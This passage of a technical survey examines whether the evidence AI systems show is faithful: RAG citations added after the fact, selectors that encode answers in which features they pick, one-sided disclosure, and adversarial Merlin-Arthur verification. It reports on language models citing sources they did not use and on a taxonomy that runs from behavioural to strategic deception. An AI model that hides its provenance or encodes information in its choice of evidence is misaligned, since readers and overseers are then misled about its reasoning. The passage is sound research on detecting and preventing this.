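# Faithfulness when a model picks the evidence it cites for its own outputs

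## What it means for shown evidence to be faithful

Many AI systems present evidence along with their outputs. An image classifier may display a stored picture that resembles the one it has just labelled, a diagnostic system may show similar past cases, a chatbot may attach links to its sentences, and a reasoning model may write out a chain of thought, the intermediate steps before its answer. All of these are shown evidence, which is faithful if it reflects what the system actually used to reach its output. In most of these systems, the same machinery produces the answer and selects the evidence, so a reader can receive a genuine and relevant source that played no part in the answer.

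The problem is easiest to see in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a search step fetches passages and a language model uses them to answer a question. The passages go into the model's context, the text of its prompt. The model also has parametric memory, which is what it learned in training and stores in its weights. A claim's provenance is which of these two sources it came from, the context or parametric memory.

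Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, take the question "What is the capital of Germany?" Suppose the search returns two documents. Document 1 contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin"; document 2 praises Berlin's night-life. The model answers "Berlin", which could have come about in several ways:

| Where "Berlin" came from | Citation shown | Correct citation? | Faithful? |
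|---|---|---|---|
| Document 1 | Document 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Memory | Document 1 | Yes | No |
| Memory | Document 2 | No | No |
| Memory | None | No citation to judge | No citation to judge |

A citation is correct if its source supports the statement it is attached to. A model may still have answered from memory and then found a document that agrees, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. Citing document 2 is a crude example, in which the model has only matched the word "Berlin". With document 1, a reader can't tell whether the model took its answer from the document or from memory, because the answer and citation are the same either way.

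### Faithful and plausible

The terms "plausible" and "faithful" come from earlier work on explaining language models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. They worry most about a judge who reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

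Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot grade faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve users' decisions does not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions with the highlights, because the sensible-looking ones accompany right answers, but the highlights would reveal nothing about which words the model relied on. For chains of thought, *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) reports a 2025 finding by Tutek and colleagues that a model's reliance on its reasoning steps matches only weakly with how supportive people judge those steps to be.

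Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find a counterexample. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. The faithfulness of citations does vary across models and datasets. When Wallat and colleagues planted answer words in relevant pages that a model had not cited, the model then cited 57% of those pages. A later reproduction, *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026), found a rate of 3% to 15% for its baseline model, depending on the dataset.

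### When a citation is faithful

Wallat and colleagues turn the general idea into three conditions. A citation links a statement to a document, and it is faithful if

- the document is among those the system retrieved,
- the document supports the claim behind the statement, and
- the document had a causal effect on that claim.

They distinguish the statement from the claim because models often attach a citation to a fragment. In an answer about penguins, the cited statement may be the single word "tallest", while the claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world.

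Most evaluations check only support, usually with a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another. Even a citation that meets all three conditions does not guarantee that the answer is true. If the search had returned a page naming Bonn as the capital and the model had repeated it, the citation would have been correct and faithful, but the answer would have been wrong.

Wallat and colleagues describe a model that draws on a document and cites it, although the document does not contain the statement. The citation reveals what the model used, so it is faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but a definition that also requires support oddly counts it as unfaithful. Both definitions count a citation as unfaithful in the more troublesome case, where the source supports the claim but played no part in producing it.

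The causal condition is hard to test, as the Berlin example shows. The model has the answer both in memory and in its context, so it will probably still answer "Berlin" without document 1, even if it copied the word from that document on the first run. An unchanged answer therefore does not prove that the citation was unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues allow for this. They expect that altering the relevant information in a cited document will lead to either a different statement or a different process behind the same statement, such as a switch to another document or to memory. A change of process is not visible from the answer alone, and they considered current methods for examining a model's internals too weak to test for it. They instead tested whether the citations stayed the same when they added irrelevant documents and the answer did not change, as they would expect of faithful citations.

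In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) name the two relations involved. Corroborative attribution looks for a source that supports an output. Its score v(z, s) is 1 if the source s corroborates the piece of output z and 0 if it does not. Corroboration can mean an exact match, a paraphrase or logical entailment. The score depends only on z and s, not on the model, so if a different model had written "Berlin", the same pages would corroborate the answer equally well.

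Contributive attribution measures how much a source mattered to a particular model M, so its score v_M(z, s) depends on M as well as on z and s. Worledge and colleagues define it for training data by comparing the model with a counterfactual one trained without the source. In one version of their definition, a source contributed if removing it from training would change the meaning of the output. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. The source contributed if the counterfactual model would answer "at least 3,000 kilometres", but not if it would answer "3,475,000 metres", which is the same length.

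Retraining a model to check one citation would be impractical. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) applies the contributive idea to passages in the context, where researchers often measure how the probability of the output changes when they remove a passage. In this sense, a faithful citation is both corroborative and contributive, while a correct but post-rationalised one is only corroborative.

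### Who picks the evidence, and when

The selector is the part of a system, or the separate model, that chooses which evidence to show. Different kinds of evidence have different selectors.

Prototype models classify an input by its similarity to a set of reference examples learned during training. For each new input, the model's own similarity scores determine which prototypes the reader sees. Neighbour methods search the training set or another archive for cases close to the new input, usually measuring closeness in the network's internal representation. The system may predict by taking a vote among these neighbours, or it may predict without them and use a separate routine to fetch them for display afterwards. Designers often present prototype models as interpretable by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg treat this as a claim that needs testing like any other. They point to attention weights,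 the numbers that govern how a language model combines information from different words, which had a similar reputation until later studies cast doubt on their faithfulness.

When a model cites sources, a search engine first picks the passages, and the model then picks which of them to cite. Wallat and colleagues studied Cohere's Command R+, which received five passages per question. It predicted which were relevant, predicted which it should cite, wrote an answer without citations and then wrote one with them. In 522 of about 1,400 answers, it cited fewer documents than it had just picked for citation, which led Wallat and colleagues to question how well the citations reflected the process. In a chain of thought, the model writes the steps itself instead of choosing from existing passages, and no outside text limits what they may contain.

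Some systems write the answer first and then search for sources to support it. Others retrieve passages, have the model answer from them, and then run a second, independent search for sources to cite. Wallat and colleagues consider both designs unfaithful by construction, because the search for citations doesn't depend on how the model produced its answer.

Retrieving sources before the model writes is more common than retrieving them afterwards. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers on text generation with evidence. Among the approaches that use outside sources, 58% retrieve them before the model writes and 18% afterwards; in 20% the user supplies the sources in the prompt, and in 4% the model searches as it writes. A system that retrieves first doesn't necessarily cite first. Schreieder and colleagues note that standard RAG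 produces no citations, so designers have to add them. The simplest way is to instruct the model to cite as it writes, which may produce faithful citations but doesn't guarantee them. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing during writing with citing afterwards on four datasets and found a trade-off between coverage and citation correctness, neither of which measures whether the model used the sources it cited.

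A system can also choose its sources before it writes. In *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a model copies relevant spans from the documents and groups them into clusters, one for each planned sentence. It then writes each sentence from its cluster and the sentences before it, and the spans in the cluster become the citation. On long-form questions, the method cited an average of 65 tokens (word pieces) per sentence, compared with 2,153 for a model that cited whole sources as it wrote. An automatic classifier judged 79% of the method's sentences supported, compared with 50% for the other model. On summaries of several documents, the method's citations were also shorter, but the supported share was 80%, compared with 89%. People needed less than half as much effort to check the facts.

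Picking the spans before writing the sentence rules out one kind of post-rationalisation, because there is no finished sentence for the model to find support for. The model may still rely on memory, though. If it already has "Berlin" in its weights, it may pick the span about Berlin for that reason, and it may add details from memory while it writes. The method makes it more likely that the spans shaped the sentence, but whether they did still has to be tested.

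### Unfaithful, misleading, deceptive

Evidence is misleading if it leaves the reader with a false belief, but whether it is faithful depends on how it relates to the model. A website could list pages under the heading "found after this answer was written". These pages would be unfaithful as evidence because the model did not use them, but they would not mislead, since nobody would think it had. Faithful evidence can also mislead. A model might base its answer about a disputed treatment on one favorable trial report and cite exactly that report, leaving a patient with the false belief that doctors agree.

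Deception requires both a misled reader and either an aim to create the false belief or a trained tendency to create it. Suppose raters prefer answers with citations because citations make them trust the answer. A model trained on those ratings could acquire a tendency to produce unwarranted trust without pursuing any goal of its own.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, use "deception" more broadly, to cover any output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs, with no aim required. Their scale runs from behavioural deception, a side effect of training, to strategic deception, where a system pursues an objective, represents that misleading someone would serve it, and selects the output on that basis. Their example is a model that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack accurate information,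 may have learned to agree with users, or may have an objective that the false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged. The output is the same in each case, so only evidence about the process or the incentives can separate these explanations. The same holds for an unfaithful citation, and a high rate of post-rationalisation is not by itself evidence of an intent to deceive.

Two entries in their taxonomy fit post-rationalised citations, whatever the cause. Provenance omission is the failure to disclose that a model generated information instead of retrieving it. Pragmatic distortion covers statements that are technically true but mislead through framing, selective emphasis or what a listener would infer. If a model answers "Berlin" from memory and adds a link to document 1, nothing in the answer is false, but it omits that the answer came from memory, and most readers will infer from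 the link that it came from the document.

The omission looks routine. *Cited but Unused* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced a fact in every retrieved passage, so that a claim with the original value could only come from memory. In the four models larger than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation, close to the rate for claims from the passages. Answers from memory with no citation, the last row of the Berlin table, were therefore rare in these models. Standard tests would seldom catch the problem. All 50 deception benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed test for fabrication, but only three touch on pragmatic distortion. Three deal with source attribution, and all of those look for invented references.

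### What a post-rationalised citation is good for

Researchers disagree about whether a model should cite documents for claims it makes from memory. Wallat and colleagues think such a claim should carry no citation, or should name "model memory" as its source. Buchmann and Gurevych want the model to cite relevant documents even when it has the information in memory, so that the reader can verify the response.

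Buchmann and Gurevych's position is the better one for a reader who only wants to check a claim. Someone who doubts that Berlin is the capital can open document 1 and find the sentence. If the document is reliable, that settles the matter, regardless of how the model produced the answer. Removing the link would make the claim harder to check without making the answer more accurate. A system could reconcile the two positions by giving the link for checking and stating separately that the answer came from memory, but it would have to track provenance reliably, which is the difficult part.

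A post-rationalised citation does not show the reader why the model gave its answer, so the quality of the source is less reason to trust the model than it seems. A reader who sees a respected medical guideline cited for a recommended dose may assume that the model followed the guideline, and may then trust its next recommendation, which is harder to check. If the dose came from the model's memory, its answer may not change when the guideline is revised, and correcting an error in the retrieved document may not correct the answer. Several citations together give the answer some support if those documents led the model to it, but they may add little if the model picked them because they agreed with the answer, since the reader cannot tell how many other documents it passed over.

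## Theory of what a choice of evidence can hide

A reader can reach a false conclusion from entirely genuine evidence because of how the system chose it. Theorists have described three ways this can happen. The choice can encode the answer, omit the fact that made the chosen evidence relevant, or present only one side of a mixed record. Most work on encoding and omission concerns classifiers whose evidence is part of the input, such as a few pixels of an image or a few words of a review. Economists have studied one-sided evidence separately, in models of sellers who decide what to tell buyers.

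### Encoding

Some explanation methods divide the work between two neural networks. A selector reads the whole input and picks a small part of it, and a predictor guesses the label from that part alone. If the predictor is usually right, the selected part would seem to contain what matters for the label. Designers often train the two networks together, so that each adapts to the other. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write the objective of this joint training as maximising the average of

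log q_pred(y | m(x, s)) − λR(s)

Here x is the input, y is its correct label, and s is the selection, a binary string marking each feature as shown or hidden. The function m(x, s) blanks out the hidden features, and q_pred is the probability that the predictor then gives to the correct label. The penalty R(s) grows with the number of features shown, and λ sets its weight. The average is over the data and the selector's choices. The objective favors accurate predictions from few features, but it does not require those features to be related to the label.

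Jethani and colleagues tested L2X, a 2018 method of this kind, on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They allowed the selector one pixel per image. From that pixel, the predictor identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a network that saw whole images. No single pixel distinguishes ten digits that well. The selector had classified the digit itself and conveyed the answer through the position of the pixel it chose. Conveying the answer through the choice of evidence instead of its content is called encoding.

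Their Lemma 1 shows that the objective favours such codes. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the objective penalises each extra feature, then the best-scoring pair of networks never shows more than one feature. With D features, a selector that shows at most one can send D + 1 different messages, one for each feature and one for showing nothing. That is enough to give every class its own message. A predictor that decodes these messages correctly is always right, so showing more features would add to the penalty without improving the predictions. On MNIST, the selector can send 785 such messages, and there are only ten digits. Showing up to two pixels would allow 307,721 messages, enough to encode finely graded probabilities as well. A further lemma extends the argument to labels that the input does not fully determine.

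The lemma describes the optimum, which real training may not reach. It also leaves open what counts as encoding in less blatant cases. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, supply a general definition. Take the values a that the reader sees in the chosen subset v, and ask how probable the label is given those values alone. Then ask again, adding the information that the selector chose v. The selection encodes if the two answers differ:

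q(y | x_v = a, selector chose v) ≠ q(y | x_v = a)

They illustrate this with a system that diagnoses either pneumonia or a cold. Its explanation shows the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when it is not. Neither is relevant to the disease, but anyone who knows the rule can tell the diagnosis from which one is shown.

The problem is harder to spot in another of their examples, a film review that reads "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." The selector identifies "not great" as the description of the film, but it shows the word "terrible" because that word is the stronger sign of a bad review in general. A reader would take "terrible" for the reviewer's opinion of the film. The word is in the text and points to the right verdict, so it resembles a post-rationalised citation more closely than a stray pixel does.

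### How a code can start by accident

Researchers who work with text call the selected words a rationale, and they use "degeneration" for cases where the selector and predictor come to rely on trivial words or punctuation. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives an admittedly cherry-picked example from a set of beer reviews. The model correctly predicted that the reviewer liked the beer's appearance, but it selected only a full stop as the rationale.

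Liu and colleagues explain how this can happen even when the data contain no misleading correlations, because the selection itself can create one. Full stops may be equally common in positive and negative reviews, but if an untrained selector happens to pick them more often from positive ones, a full stop predicts a positive label among the selected rationales. The predictor learns this pattern, and its success rewards the selector for picking full stops from positive reviews even more often.

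To show how easily a predictor comes to rely on such patterns, they trained a selector to pick about 10% of each review, with no reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on these excerpts reached about 95% training accuracy. A predictor that had learned from full reviews reached only about 58% on the same excerpts, so they contained little real sentiment. The first predictor did not do as well on new reviews, which suggests that it had memorised much of its training set. The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that high training accuracy proves little about a rationale more strongly than the conclusion that a stable code had formed.

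These findings weaken a claimed advantage of rationale methods, which Liu and colleagues describe as a guarantee that unselected text contributes nothing to the prediction. The predictor never receives that text, but the selector does, and its choice of evidence can carry information about the unselected text to the predictor.

### Leaving out what made the evidence relevant

Doctors test patients with chest pain for troponin, a marker of heart injury. Jethani and colleagues imagine a model that predicts whether such a patient will die. If the troponin result is abnormal, images of the heart are most informative. If it is normal, the pain may have nothing to do with the heart, and a chest X-ray may be more useful. An explanation that shows only the heart images omits the test result that made them relevant. Jethani and colleagues call troponin a control-flow feature, one that affects the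 outcome only by determining which other features matter.

Their Lemma 2 shows that joint training favours leaving such features out. It assumes that the label comes from a decision tree in which each branch ends in a different set of features. A selector that shows only the features at the end of the branch allows predictions as good as one that also shows the features that led there, because the predictor can identify the branch from the set of features it receives. The shorter selection has a smaller penalty, so training favours it. In the medical example, the predictor can infer from receiving a heart image that troponin was abnormal, so it does not need the troponin result.

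They tested this on three artificial datasets with eleven features, one of which acted as a switch between two formulas for the label. Jointly trained methods included the switch in their selections in 24% to 62% of cases. At the optimum they would never have included it, but training was incomplete, and L2X sometimes had to select more features than it needed. The omission could not be detected from accuracy, because the joint method INVASE included the switch less than half the time and still predicted about as well as a method that always included it.

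Puli and colleagues reduce the problem to three fair coins, a, b and c. If c lands heads, the label matches a 90% of the time; if c lands tails, it matches b 90% of the time. The explanation shows whichever of a and b is relevant and never shows c. Suppose it shows that a landed heads. Given only that a landed heads, the probability that the label is heads is 70%, because the label depends on a only half the time. Someone who also knows that the explanation shows a only when c lands heads would put the probability at 90%. The two figures differ, so leaving out c counts as encoding under their definition.

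The harm to the reader is different, though, because the pixel in L2X's explanation is irrelevant, while the heart image is relevant and may well convince a cardiologist. But the cardiologist cannot tell from it when the model would stop relying on such images. A chain of thought that never mentions the hint that decided its answer leaves out the same kind of information.

### One-sided evidence

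Suppose that ten studies have tested a claim, and that three favour it and seven go against it. A study favours the claim with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, independently of the others. Before seeing any studies, a reader considers the claim as likely to be true as false. A system then shows the three favourable studies. What the reader should conclude depends on what the reader knows about the selection:

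| What the reader sees and knows | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Three favourable studies, taken to be all there are | 93% |
| All ten studies | 3% |
| Three favourable studies out of ten, from a system that shows three whenever it can find them | 62% |

Each favourable study multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. Three of them raise the odds from 1 to 12.7, or a probability of 93%. Each unfavourable study divides the odds by the same factor. The full record has four more unfavourable studies than favourable ones, so it gives the claim a probability of 3%.

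The reader in the last row treats the display as evidence about the selector's search. At least three of ten studies will be favourable 99.8% of the time if the claim is true, and 61.7% of the time if it is false. Finding three is therefore only weak evidence, and raises the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 62%. The evidence is weaker still when the system has more studies to choose from. With thirty, it would almost always find three favourable ones even for a false claim, so the reader's probability would stay at 50%.

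The gap between 93% and 62% also fits Puli and colleagues' definition, because knowing that the selector chose these studies changes the probability of the claim. The predictor in L2X has learned to use that information, but the careless reader here doesn't have it and so overestimates the strength of the evidence.

### When silence gives the sender away

Economists call situations like this disclosure games. A sender, such as a seller, holds evidence that it can show or withhold but cannot forge. A receiver, such as a buyer, knows this and draws conclusions. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the central result in 1981. As *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises it, a sender that can prove any true claim ends up revealing everything, which is called unravelling. The sellers with the best evidence show it. Buyers then think less of the sellers who stay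 silent, so those with the next-best evidence show theirs too, and so on down to the worst.

Unravelling would solve the problem of the ten studies if the reader knew that ten existed and that the system could show any number of them. A system with ten favourable studies would show all ten, so a reader who saw nine would infer that the tenth went against the claim, and a reader who saw three would infer the same of the other seven. The reader would then reach the same 3% from three favourable studies as from the full record, without seeing the unfavourable ones.

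Unravelling depends on the reader being suspicious. In the model in *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), whenever full disclosure is possible, the receiver can sustain it by assuming the worst about a sender who stays silent. A reader who sees three studies and takes them for the whole record does not make that assumption, and experiments that show people one-sided evidence test how common this mistake is. Unravelling can also fail when the reader reasons perfectly, and several of the conditions that make it fail are normal in systems that cite sources.

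Unravelling fails if the reader does not know how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove that it has no more. Someone reading a chatbot's citations is usually in this position. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* traces the result to Dye's work of 1985 and to a 2003 model by Shin, in which the evidence is a set of yes-or-no signals and the sender can show any of them. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) applies the same idea to large datasets, where the sender drops whatever observations it likes and the receiver does not know how many there were. Suppose our reader thinks three studies and ten studies are equally likely to exist, and knows that the system shows every favourable study and hides the rest. Seeing three favourable studies then leads to a probability of only 55%, because they could be all of a small literature or a slanted selection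 from a larger one.

Evidence may also be only partly verifiable. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) describes this as a case where some senders have no message that distinguishes them from all the others. A limit on citations has this effect, because if systems can show only three sources, one with nine favourable studies looks the same as one with three. This is why the reader in the table stops at 62%.

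Disclosure can also have drawbacks, for instance because each additional source takes up space and attention. *Random Disclosure Costs* shows that a drawback prevents unravelling only if it outweighs the benefit of disclosing.

Another obstacle is that the reader may have only a few possible actions. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies receivers who choose from a finite list, such as a consumer deciding between a few products. Suppose a patient will take a supplement if the probability that it works is above 50%. A system that wants the patient to take it can show three favourable studies whenever it has at least three. Even a patient who understands this policy estimates the probability at 62% and takes the supplement. A system with nine favourable studies gains nothing by showing more than three, so the chain of disclosures doesn't start.

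Finally, the classic argument assumes that every sender wants to push the receiver's beliefs in the same direction. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) notes that this assumption fails in many settings. It may fail for a chatbot that learned to agree with its users, which would argue for a claim with one person and against it with another. A reader shown three favourable studies by such a system would have to work out which opinion the system had attributed to them before discounting the studies.

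### Scoring a selection with an independent predictor

Jethani and colleagues propose EVAL-X, a test whose evaluator cannot use the selector's code because it never learned it. They train a separate predictor on random subsets of the input, showing or hiding each feature with equal probability. The pattern of shown and hidden features is then unrelated to the label, so the predictor can learn only from the features' values. After training, they give the predictor the features the selector chose and measure its accuracy.

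They also built a method, REAL-X, that trains its own predictor in this way and rewards the selector for serving that predictor. BASE-X is a jointly trained version of the same method, which they used for comparison. On MNIST, the methods scored as follows:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
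| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's 11.4% is close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. Its accuracy also fell to near chance on chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart and the data was split about evenly between the two classes. L2X scored 75.0% with its own predictor but 54.0% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis, and they put REAL-X first almost every time. Their ranking agrees with EVAL-X here, but it measures plausibility and could not replace EVAL-X.

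EVAL-X can score an encoding selection above one that doesn't encode when the selector may show only a few features. Puli and colleagues prove that a selection with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes, but a selector limited in this way usually cannot reach that score. In the coin example, the evaluator would be right 90% of the time on the explanation that hides c, and only 50% of the time on one that always shows c. REAL-X showed the switch in every case in the artificial datasets, but there it could select enough features to include both the switch and the other relevant features.

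Deliberate gaming is also easy. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports a method that picks words from a film review by how strongly they are associated with the model's verdict, without examining how the model reached it. With ten tokens per review, its selections scored 83.7% under EVAL-X, too high for the test to flag them. EVAL-X can't detect this kind of post-rationalisation because words such as "terrible" do predict a bad review, regardless of who chose them or why.

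Puli and colleagues respond with a test called STRIPE-X, which also accounts for how much the choice itself reveals about the label once the shown values are known. They prove that it ranks every non-encoding selection above every encoding one. They used it to find encoding in a large language model's explanations of the sentiment of film reviews, even though they had prompted the model to avoid encoding.

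Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, argue that REAL-X reduces leakage without removing its cause. They prove that a selection leaks no information if and only if its probability depends only on the values it shows, so changing a hidden feature must not change that probability. In their example, two independent features are each 0 or 1, and the label is their sum. A selector can show the first feature when both are 1, the second when exactly one is 1, and nothing when both are 0. The predictor then gets every label right from an average of 0.75 features, though an explanation without leakage would need both.

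Their remedy, SUWR, is a selector that starts with every feature hidden and reveals features in steps. It bases each step only on what it has already revealed, and it cannot hide a feature once revealed. Such a selector could not choose between heart images and a chest X-ray based on a troponin result without first revealing that result. This condition is demanding for systems that cite, because a language model's choice of citations can depend on retrieved passages that the reader never sees.

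### An adversary for the selector

Another remedy keeps the selector free to read everything but adds an opponent. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) borrows its set-up from interactive proofs in computer science, where a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrustworthy prover. A classifier called Arthur sees only a selected part of the input. Sometimes Merlin selects the part to lead Arthur to the correct class, and sometimes Morgana selects it to lead him to the wrong one. Arthur is not told who selected it, and he may answer "Don't know!"

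They explain the effect with pictures of boats and islands, in which sea and sky are equally common in both classes. Merlin and Arthur could agree on a code, with sea for boats and sky for islands. Morgana can then send the sky from a picture of a boat, and Arthur will call the picture an island. To avoid being fooled, Arthur has to answer "Don't know!" to both sea and sky. This makes the code useless, so Merlin has to send something that Morgana cannot find in pictures of the other class, such as part of the boat.

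Liu and colleagues use a similar opponent against degenerate rationales. It searches negative reviews for text that the predictor classifies as positive, and positive reviews for text that it classifies as negative. They then train the predictor to treat the text it finds as uninformative. On the beer reviews, the resulting rationales matched those marked by people better than the standard method's did in all nine comparisons, by up to 9 points on a 100-point scale.

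Two quantities measure how well Arthur does. Completeness is the share of inputs that he classifies correctly from Merlin's selections. Soundness is the share on which Morgana fails to fool him, because he either gives the correct class or declines to answer. Wäldchen and colleagues compute each for both classes and use the lower value. Neither is very informative alone, because an Arthur who always declined would have perfect soundness, and L2X can reach high completeness when nobody tests soundness.

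Theorem 2.7 connects the two to the information in Merlin's selections. For a fixed Merlin strategy, let ε be the share of inputs on which the best possible Arthur fails against the strongest possible Morgana. Arthur fails on an input if Merlin does not convince him or Morgana fools him. Then there is a set containing at least 1 − ε of the data on which Merlin's selections fully determine the class. To see why, suppose Arthur does not fail on either of two inputs, and the feature Merlin selects from one also appears in the other. The two inputs must belong to the same class, because otherwise Morgana could send that feature from the other input and fool Arthur.

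The theorem applies to most of the data but not all of it, and Wäldchen and colleagues show why this matters with a dataset of fish and fruit. One class contains six pictures that each show a different fish, and one picture of six fruits. The other class contains a separate picture of each of those fruits, and one picture of all six fish. Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. This fails only on the two crowded pictures, so ε is 2 out of 14, or one-seventh. But each fish and each fruit appears once in each class, so Arthur and Merlin do well using features that individually give no information about the class. If we remove the two crowded pictures, every fish and every fruit does determine the class, as the theorem states.

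To cover the whole dataset, Wäldchen and colleagues need two more quantities. The asymmetric feature correlation, κ, measures how far features that spread over many inputs in one class crowd into a few in the other; it is 6 for the fish and fruit. The relative success rate, α, compares Morgana's skill at finding persuasive features with Merlin's. Precision is the chance that an input containing Merlin's feature has the class for which he chose it. With two equally common classes, their Theorem 2.11 states that

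precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)ε_s)

where ε_c and ε_s are the failure rates for completeness and soundness. If both rates are 10% and κ and α are 1, precision is at least 80%. For the fish and fruit, both rates are one-seventh. With κ = 6 the formula guarantees a precision of only 36%, which is worse than a coin toss but true, since the actual figure is 50%. Anyone who assumed that κ was 1 would arrive at a false guarantee of 71%. Wäldchen and colleagues can't confirm that κ is small for a real dataset. They conjecture that Merlin would find it hard to exploit a large one.

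In an experiment on census data, the game countered deliberate concealment. Wäldchen and colleagues trained a classifier to accept only men, let Merlin send it one feature about each person, and penalised Merlin for sending the person's sex. They first removed marital status and relationship from the data, because these reveal sex on their own and Merlin could have sent them instead of using a code. Without Morgana, Merlin used "education" as a code for men and "working hours" for women, so the classifier still discriminated but the features it received didn't show this openly. When the researchers required high soundness, Merlin went back to sending sex despite the penalty. Under a still larger penalty, Merlin hid the person's sex, but accuracy fell to 45%, so the discrimination stopped.

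### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorems concern how informative Merlin's selections are about the class, taking the data as given. If the data contain a misleading correlation, a feature can be highly informative without having any causal connection to the outcome.

The game also offers only partial protection against one-sided evidence. Suppose Arthur is judging the claim with the ten studies. If he accepts three favourable studies as proof, Morgana can supply them for 62% of false claims. If he demands six, Merlin can supply them for 85% of true claims and Morgana for only 5% of false ones. Training against Morgana would therefore push Arthur towards a stricter standard, but Merlin could still leave out the unfavourable studies. If six of the ten studies favour a claim and Merlin shows only those six, a reader who takes them for the whole record will put the probability that the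 claim is true at 99%, while the full record supports 84%.

Pixels are a poor unit for this game because there are so many of them and people struggle to interpret scattered patches. In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026) have Merlin and Morgana select concepts instead. A separate, fixed model first turns each image into scores for a vocabulary of concepts, and Arthur sees up to 32 of them. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, completeness rose from 35% with pixels to 67% with concepts, and soundness was above 99% with both. The concept version depends on the model that supplies the concepts, which may assign them wrongly. Turan and colleagues also point out that κ and α cannot in general be estimated from data, and they treat the theory as motivation for their method, not as something their experiments measured.

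*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Merlin-Arthur game to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Arthur is a language model that receives a question and a retrieved passage. Merlin blanks out parts of the passage to make the correct answer more likely, and Morgana does so to make Arthur give a wrong one. Trying every combination would take too long, so each player tries blanking out one word or sentence at a time, then combines the most effective choices. The theory assumes two classes, so Deiseroth and colleagues treat the correct answer as one class and all other answers as the second. Their training reduced wrong answers to Morgana's passages by 25 to 60 percentage points compared with the original models. They also use completeness and soundness to calculate a lower bound on the information that passes from the context to the answer.

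That bound rests on the formula without κ and α, which would give 71% for the fish and fruit. It also doesn't account for parametric memory. The original Arthur knows nothing about an input except the part he receives, so a correct answer has to come from that part. A language model also sees the question, and if it already knows the answer, as in the Berlin example, it can give that answer whatever Merlin or Morgana does to the passage. Its completeness and soundness would then both be perfect, and the formula would overstate how much information the model took from the passage. Deiseroth and colleagues do check whether the correct answer appears in the passage, but this shows only that the passage supports the answer, not that the model used it. To find out whether the model used the passage, an experimenter has to make the passage contradict the model's memory.

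## Audits of models that predict from prototypes and neighbours

Some models calculate their answers from the examples they show, so their explanations seem faithful by construction. Researchers have tested this most closely on ProtoPNet, a prototype-based image classifier that Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, and on its successors. They found that the comparisons do determine the answer, but that the pictures often misrepresent what the network compared.

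### How ProtoPNet reaches an answer

The standard test for these models is CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. ProtoPNet classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a coarse grid, typically 7 by 7, with a vector (a list of numbers) at each position. Each vector is supposed to describe the patch of the image at that position.
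2. The model compares every vector on the grid with every prototype. Prototypes are also vectors, and each species usually has ten.
3. For each prototype, the model keeps only the highest similarity found anywhere on the grid.
4. For each species, the model multiplies these similarities by learned weights and adds them up. The species with the highest total wins.

Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, give the similarity between a grid vector z and a prototype p as

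s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where d² is the squared distance between z and p, and ε is 0.0001. Two identical vectors score 9.2, while vectors at a squared distance of 1 score only 0.7. If the best match for a prototype scores 3 and its weight for cardinals is 1.2, it adds 3.6 to the total for cardinals.

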